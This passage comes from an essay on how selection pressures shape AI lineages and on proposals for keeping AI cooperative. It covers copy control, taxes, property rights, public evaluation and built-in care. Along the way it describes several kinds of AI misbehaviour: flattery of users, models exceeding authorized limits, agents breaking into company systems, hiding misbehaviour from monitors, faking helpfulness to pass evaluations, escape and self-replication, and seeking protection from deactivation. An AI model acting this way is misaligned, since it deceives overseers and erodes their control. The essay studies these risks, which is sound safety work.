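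OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but a trial group of users liked it, and their ratings persuaded the company to go ahead. Users complained after the release. People can rate individual flattering answers highly and still object when they see the overall pattern, so whether selection favours flattery depends on which reaction the company measures.

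The complaints also support Boudry's case for domestication, because OpenAI noticed an unwanted trait and removed it within days. But this flattery was crude enough for people to joke about. A model only slightly more flattering than the one before it, which users enjoyed and nobody complained about, would have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

GPT-4o's later history shows how users' attachment can keep a model running. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed this decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Some had grown attached to it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) says these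 customers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

GPT-4o resembles Hendrycks's example of a system that people keep because losing it would disrupt their lives. Its users campaigned to keep it, without any action by the model. OpenAI brought it back only for paying customers and retired it from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026. By then, 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. That figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had no access.

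OpenAI justified retiring the older model partly by citing improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that would make the change easier. If a company gives its new models the qualities that made customers attached to an old one, those qualities spread even after the old model is retired.

### What developers reject

Developers can also stop a model before it reaches any customers. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. OpenAI held the model back much as a breeder would hold back an aggressive dog. However, when the lead changes hands every seven weeks or so, even a short delay can make a company lose its position.

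But OpenAI reportedly kept using Astra's base model, the model as it was after the main stage of training and before developers shaped its behaviour, for further training. OpenAI therefore rejected one variant but kept its lineage. Rejecting the variant should be enough to remove the fault if it arose in the later stages of training. If it came from the base model, Astra's successors may inherit it, and some may show it less clearly in tests.

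Boudry is optimistic about this kind of selection. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the race to release models has also given companies a strong incentive to develop better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. The scores may have risen because models behave better or because they have become better at passing the tests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized AI models when their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

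Competition also affects the rules developers use to reject models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had changed this policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The stricter rule disappeared without Anthropic failing in the market, because the company could foresee what it might lose by keeping the rule.

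A company that pauses alone might lose its customers to a less careful rival, which is a reasonable defence of the change. Every developer can make the same argument, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. These two decisions are too few to establish whether caution or competition usually wins, but they suggest that developers apply their standards most reliably when doing so doesn't threaten the company's survival.

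### Copying without people's help

In all these cases, people decided which models to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems would have to make the copies themselves and keep them running. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills this would take, such as obtaining money and computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that leading models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

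The Institute cautions that these were simplified tasks in controlled environments. A real escape would require a system to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing, and the Institute thought current models were unlikely to manage that. If an escape took five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would work only 8% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it would work 59% of the time, so moderate improvements in each skill could make a large difference. Repeated attempts would also help, unless someone noticed the failures.

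In Lo and Zhao's model, selection stops favouring help once a lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches a certain level. The tests also do not show how close any lineage is to that level, because making one copy on a working server is much easier than rebuilding a lineage after its data centre has failed.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which language models copy themselves and pass on variations to their copies. Leading AI models wrote the code that serves as the replicators' genome. The replicators met two of Lewontin's three conditions, variation and inheritance, but the experimenters had not yet observed selection. The simplest replicator already copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so the experimenters built a deliberately poor one to see whether selection could improve it.

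In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own computer systems. The incident is evidence of what such agents can do and how badly a test can go wrong. But natural selection requires reproduction with inherited differences, and breaking into a computer isn't reproduction.

### Who would pay for an escaped system

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have spread without the consent of the machines' owners for decades. In November 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a worm that spread to thousands of computers. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to install another copy one time in seven even if the machine reported having one, because someone might have set up the machine to give a false answer. The extra copies slowed computers down so much that people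 quickly noticed.

A quiet computer worm can last for years. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines, and security companies were still finding it more than a decade later. It survived mainly on computers whose owners had not installed updates. Most worms change only when their authors rewrite them. Boudry, who considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, notes that some alter their own code to get past antivirus software. He thinks AI systems will probably escape or be let loose at some point, though he doesn't expect a catastrophe.

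A large AI model is harder to hide and more expensive to run than a computer worm, which is small and uses little electricity on the machines it infects. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, and it needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed. If a suitable server rented for $16 an hour, running one copy continuously would cost about $140,000 a year. An escaped system would have to earn that money, steal it, or take over machines whose owners would probably notice the missing capacity.

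Two developments could make it easier for AI agents to copy themselves. Quantization and better training allow smaller models to do more, and many people already run small models on their own computers. An agent could also copy only the software that directs it and use a commercial model over the internet. That software may be as small as a computer worm, but the model's provider can close the account. Such an agent would still depend on people, though it might use stolen passwords to get access without their goodwill.

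Customers, investors and hobbyists currently pay for nearly all the computing that AI systems use. Qwen's models, which their developer released to the public, reached 942 million downloads by March 2026. As long as AI systems get far more computing power by being useful to people than by stealing it, most selection will take place among systems that people chose to run, though those people may still choose systems that harm others.

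## Proposals for keeping cooperation stable

People can still decide which AI systems multiply as long as they pay for nearly all the computing those systems use. Some proposals are meant to preserve this power, and others to find a way to keep AI systems cooperating after people lose it. Nearly all of them cost someone money or slow their growth, so competitors have a reason to avoid them.

### Human control of copying

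Müller and colleagues want people to "gate" replication, so that no AI system can copy itself without permission, and to treat model variants as genetic material. They also propose changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release on their paper, human control of AI reproduction has to be centralized, "absolute and complete", because anything less would select most strongly for traits that help a system escape.

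Rana and Singh describe what this might require in practice. A regulator would ask five questions about a deployed system:

- Can it start new instances by itself?
- Do its memories, prompts, tools or code persist from one version to the next?
- Can it change them?
- Does something, such as profit or a test score, favour some versions over others?
- Can it act on the world through browsers, cloud servers, robots or institutions?

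Under one proposal, the developer of a high-impact system would record its lineage and give each agent variant a revocable digital signature. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision. But revoking a signature stops a variant only on machines that check signatures, and people who run a copy on their own hardware can remove the check.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry endorses a narrower rule, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He rejects his opponents' general appeal to the precautionary principle, which they take from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, but he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of that principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

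Strict control can backfire if evaluators make mistakes. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of variant while people restrict copying. The first is openly self-directed. The second really helps people, which reduces its copies by 10%. The third gives up 15% of its copies to look helpful, and the fourth gives up 20% to copy itself outside human control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten instances of the first two kinds, and every instance they judge self-directed loses part of its copies. The table shows each kind's growth factor, relative to 1 for a self-directed instance that nobody penalizes.

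| Copies lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Really helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Genuinely helpful variants grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed variants outgrow them. Above it, mistaken penalties slow helpful variants so much that those faking helpfulness grow faster. With a penalty of 100%, genuinely helpful variants would grow fastest only if evaluators misjudged fewer than one helpful instance in 18. A ban on self-copying makes escape harder, but it doesn't make helpfulness any harder to fake.

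People also can't credibly threaten to switch off an AI system unless they can manage without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent takes resources and helps only when AI fails. In their example, with 50 AI generations to a human generation, people stay independent enough to control AI if it has a 1% chance of failing in each AI generation, but not if the chance is 0.2%. More reliable AI could therefore weaken human control, because fewer people would keep the skills and equipment to do without it.

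### Whether controls survive competition

*Scientific slop*, a paper about generative AI in genomics, argues that restraint on a technology has succeeded only when people had a substitute, competitors gained little by defecting, or regulators could target a single chokepoint, and that AI meets none of these conditions. Its example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to contain genetic engineering experiments. They relaxed the rules within a decade as competition grew, but they had also found the work less dangerous than they had feared, so this was not simply a failure of restraint.

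The claim about chokepoints seems too strong for the largest AI models, which need advanced chips and enormous data centres that few companies can build. It is more convincing for small models and for weights that anyone can already download. Control over chips will also restrict fewer AI systems each year if cheaper hardware becomes able to run models with the same abilities.

Competitors gain more from breaking some rules than others. A company earns little from an agent that it can't bill for, update or stop, so a ban on releasing such agents could hold despite commercial rivalry. The ban would not stop vandals or a state that wanted a self-spreading weapon. Central control over all AI reproduction would require much more of companies and states. Müller and his colleagues warn that greater cognitive ability itself weakens control, so a cautious authority might have to hold back the most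 capable systems. Every company and army would then gain by evading the authority's limits.

Control is also unlikely to stay perfect. If ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of letting a self-copying lineage escape, the chance that none escapes in 20 years is only 13%. An escape need not be a disaster if defenders can remove every variant of the lineage faster than it grows, so any system of control needs a way to find and remove escaped copies as well as prevent escapes.

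### One coordinating authority

Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more radical argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop selection from eliminating everything people value.

Bostrom describes two outcomes that could arise without anyone wanting them. In the first, uploads hire specialized modules to handle arithmetic, language and eventually their own decisions. He likens uploads who prefer to do their own thinking to people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors displace them. The result might be a rich and complex society that contains no conscious beings. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but selection favours only constant dull work, so humour, love and play disappear.

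He also warns against taking comfort in how well evolution has gone so far. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing intelligent observers, any observers who did exist would look back on a long record of success.

Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government. A singleton would change which kinds of being have the highest fitness, for example by limiting copying or subsidizing traits that competition would otherwise eliminate. His argument depends on whether unregulated competition would eliminate those traits, and he says we have no strong reason to assume that it would or that it wouldn't.

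Partial coordination might fail. In the earlier example, a self-directed variant that started at 1% of the population overtook the helpful one, so a coalition that made 99% of AI instances helpful could still lose its majority. But the coalition doesn't need everyone to join if it can withhold enough chips and electricity to keep outsiders' instances from growing faster than its own. A treaty among the countries that control the chip supply might therefore be enough, as long as they control it.

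The danger of a singleton is concentrated power. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, accepts that one could be good, bad or neutral, and favours a good one because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to. Today a bad government may lose a war, or its people and businesses may move to other countries. A bad singleton would have no such competitors, so its mistakes could last indefinitely.

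A company could also end up in this position. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one laboratory sells human-level AI so cheaply that others have little reason to build their own. The story ends well because the laboratory's researchers are all trustworthy and resist the temptations of power. Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable. Selection would also continue inside any such organization, because its officials and AI systems would still compete for budgets and influence. The winners might not be those who served the organization's purpose best.

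Limiting the authority to one task, such as licensing AI copies, would make it less dangerous. But it would still have to be strong enough to overrule the most powerful states and companies, and an organization that strong may be hard to keep to one task.

### Rights to trade and own property

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, would rely on trade more than control. In a 2026 article, they propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts and hold property. Mohseni explains that these rights are meant to allow repeated trade that benefits both sides. At present, a promise to an AI system is worth little, because its owner can take back the payment or switch the system off. A system that could keep its earnings, and sue people who broke their contracts with it, would have something to lose by turning against humans.

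In the earlier repeated game, an AI lineage kept cooperating with people until it could earn 3.78 units a year without them. If other AI systems and companies refused to trade with any lineage that broke its agreements with people, and this lowered that lineage's earnings by 2 units a year, cooperation would last until the lineage could earn 5.78 units a year without people, before that loss. Law could therefore protect people after they had stopped being useful, as long as AI systems needed the same law to deal with each other. Mohseni attributes a similar hope to Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters most, because people could then live on retirement income from what they own.

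Property law might not protect people, because AI systems could respect each other's property and still take people's. European settlers similarly often enforced strict property law among themselves while seizing indigenous peoples' land. The law would protect people only if excluding them threatened something that AI systems wanted to keep.

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that trade would restrain the most capable AI systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni's main objection is that the gains from trade disappear as AI systems become independent. This objection therefore limits how long the trade proposal could work but doesn't refute it.

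Another worry is that AI systems could obey the law and still end up owning almost everything. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and AI systems with 10%. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 20%, AI systems own half of all wealth after about 16 years and 99% after about 51. By then people would be twelve times richer in money terms, but they could still be unable to afford land or energy if those prices had risen faster.

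These rights also conflict with human control of copying. An AI system with its own money could rent servers and pay for its own copies, which Rana and Singh want to forbid. Lawmakers could let AI systems own property but require a human licence for every copy. That would keep people in charge of reproduction but make the rights less valuable to a lineage, because it couldn't freely spend its earnings on more copies.

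Selection could also favor AI systems that are good at winning rights. Hendrycks suggests that some AI systems may take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments might respond by granting them a right not to be deactivated. Systems could then last longer by appealing to compassion than by trading fairly.

### Ownership, taxes and guaranteed incomes

If wages fall below the cost of living, people will need income from something other than work. They could own shares in AI companies, either directly or through a public fund. In the fitness formula, however, a dividend slows a lineage's growth just as any other spending on humans does. If an instance pays its owners 2 units per cycle, its lineage grows by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5. A lineage that pays no dividends therefore outgrows one that does, but its owners get no income from their shares until they sell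 them.

A tax avoids this problem by treating all lineages alike. Suppose a government collects 2 units per cycle from every instance, including those that would not help people voluntarily, and gives the money to people. Every self-directed lineage then grows by 1.4.

A tax on copying can have the same effect while the AI population is growing. If a 25% tax raises the cost of a new copy from 20 units to 25, an instance with a surplus of 10 makes 0.4 copies per cycle and pays 2 units in tax. But once hardware runs out and the population stops growing, this tax brings in money only when instances are replaced. A tax on computing power in use would still pay people an income.

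The government could also use either tax to reward helpful systems. If an instance that spends 2 units on people pays no tax, both variants grow by 1.4 and the self-directed one loses its advantage. The government would then need to know which instances had really helped.

A lineage that escaped the tax would still grow by 1.5, so it could eventually overtake those that paid. Software can move to a country with lower taxes in seconds, but a data centre can't, so taxing buildings and electricity would be easier than taxing the AI systems themselves. Countries might still compete for new data centres by offering lower rates.

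A guaranteed income works only if somebody limits the number of recipients. Bostrom points out that a programme that promised every upload a minimum income, while allowing unlimited copying, would quickly go bankrupt. For example, a fund that could support 1,000 times its current number of recipients and grows by 50% a year would be unable to pay everyone after 11 months if the number of recipients doubled every month. The human population grows far too slowly to cause this problem, so a guarantee for humans alone could be affordable.

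The harder question is what would make the stronger party keep paying. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the dividend by about half. Alaskans could at least vote against him, but people whose votes and work no longer mattered to those who ran the economy would have less protection.

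People can also sell what protects them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small number of buyers acquired much of the country's industry. Barring owners from selling their shares would prevent this, but only while a government enforced the rule.

Economic growth makes it cheaper to support people, but Mohseni argues that this gives an independent AI system no reason to do so unless it cares about them. If AI systems remain tools, growth likewise gives the people who control them no reason to support others they don't care about. Mohseni therefore recommends committing AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development, because the AI side would have more bargaining power in any later deal. Such a commitment would have to bind systems that might eventually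 outthink whoever enforced it.

### Paying for real help

In Lo and Zhao's model, careful judging of AI systems can die out because people free-ride. Governments usually deal with free-riding by making everybody pay. Lo and Zhao call for institutions that evaluate AI behaviour and direct resources to systems that really benefit people. A publicly funded agency could publish its evaluations and give cheap computing power to the systems that pass, or advise the government on which systems to buy.

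The rewards would have to be large. With evaluators who are right 95% of the time, the earlier example required a reward of about 11% of an instance's normal copies. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on new AI capacity and all instances helped, the programme would cost about $106 billion a year. If customers also paid a 5% premium for systems that served them at other people's expense, the reward would have to rise to about 17%.

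Smaller rewards could still be worthwhile. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of the random combinations of values that Lo and Zhao tried, and a reward of 5% raised that proportion to 10.7%.

A larger reward also increases the benefit of looking helpful. Using several evaluators with different methods would make cheating harder, but it would also reject more helpful systems. If each of three evaluators independently misses 20% of fakes, only 0.8% pass all three. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of helpful systems, 27% of those fail at least one test. If the evaluators share a blind spot, a system that fools one of them may fool them all. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population they monitor, because self-directed monitors have no reason to report their own kind.

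Public funding for AI evaluation doesn't end free-riding between countries. A country that pays for good evaluation helps the whole world, but its own AI companies may lose customers to foreign companies that skip the tests. Companies will also know more about their systems than the agency evaluating them does, and they will lobby that agency.

Lo and Zhao find that rewards for help should already be in place when human control over copying ends. Suppose there are no such rewards, people respond to AI systems at random, and helping reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5%. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of a fully helpful variant to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value. Even if people then introduce good rewards, the helpful variant has to recover from that much lower level.

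### Care for people built into AI systems

If people eventually lose both their usefulness and their control, cooperation will last only if AI systems want to help them. Mohseni calls this care mutualism, as opposed to exchange, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Hendrycks also lists carefully designing AI systems' motives as a possible remedy. Developers would have to create this care, and it would have to survive after AI systems took over the design of their successors.

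AI designers have foresight, which biological evolution lacks. A system that cared about people could test every successor for that care and refuse to build one that lacked it. Selection also needs variation to act on. Lo and Zhao show that if no fully self-directed variant exists, the least helpful variant present takes over, but selection alone can't produce a less helpful one. Care would therefore last if all AI systems cared about people and passed this on perfectly.

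Perfect inheritance is hard to achieve. Suppose each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving care and 1,000 lineages redesign themselves in every generation. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them loses its care in the first generation, and that lineage can then outgrow the others. Anyone could also build a new lineage without care. A lineage could preserve its care by copying itself exactly, but it would fall behind competitors that kept improving. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

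A caring lineage might avoid this disadvantage by putting everything into its own growth until it was secure, and only then helping people. Helping people, like almost any goal, gives a system a reason to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in a line quoted by Quillette, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Selection would not act against the lineage while it waited. But people couldn't distinguish it from a self-directed lineage, might penalize it as one, and might need help long before it was secure enough to give any.

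Caring systems could do more by refusing to trade with lineages that neglect people. However, systems that imposed these sanctions would be at a disadvantage to caring systems that didn't, so free-riding could return among the AI systems. Economic growth could also make care much easier to protect by reducing the share of resources people need. In the earlier example from Mohseni's model, monitors had to catch more than 40% of self-directed variants because helpful ones left people 20% of their resources. If people could live well on 1%, monitors would have to catch only about 2%, although people will always need some land, food and energy.

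What the systems care about also matters. Mohseni shows that caring about a measurable stand-in for human welfare protects people less than caring about their welfare. A lineage that cared about reported happiness could pass this concern on unchanged for a thousand generations while getting better at producing happy reports. People may also want to be able to correct AI systems, and a lineage that controlled its own succession would have to pass on its willingness to accept correction. If accepting correction slowed a lineage down, selection would act against this willingness as well.

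The table sets out what each proposal relies on and when it would fail.

| Proposal | Mechanism it relies on | Condition under which it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of copying | People decide which variants reproduce | Variants fake helpfulness or escape faster than people find and remove them |
| Ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Developers lose more than they gain from a release | Someone wants uncontrolled spread, or an agent escapes by accident and defenders can't contain it |
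| One coordinating authority | No competitor can gain by ignoring the rules | Outsiders get enough resources to grow faster, or the authority stops serving people |
| Rights to contract, own property and sue | Peaceful trade pays better than conflict | AI systems lose little by breaking agreements with people, or outbid them for what they need |
| Human ownership of AI companies | Owners receive part of what AI systems earn | Owners sell their shares, or can no longer enforce their claims |
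| Taxes on computing or copying | Every lineage gives up the same share | Some lineages avoid the tax, or governments stop passing the money on |
| Guaranteed incomes | People receive enough to live on without working | The number of recipients outgrows the fund, or whoever controls the money stops paying |
| Public evaluation and rewards | Helping people brings a lineage more resources | Faking help costs less than helping, or other income outweighs the reward |
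| Built-in care | Successors inherit the motive to help | A lineage without care appears, grows faster and escapes sanctions |
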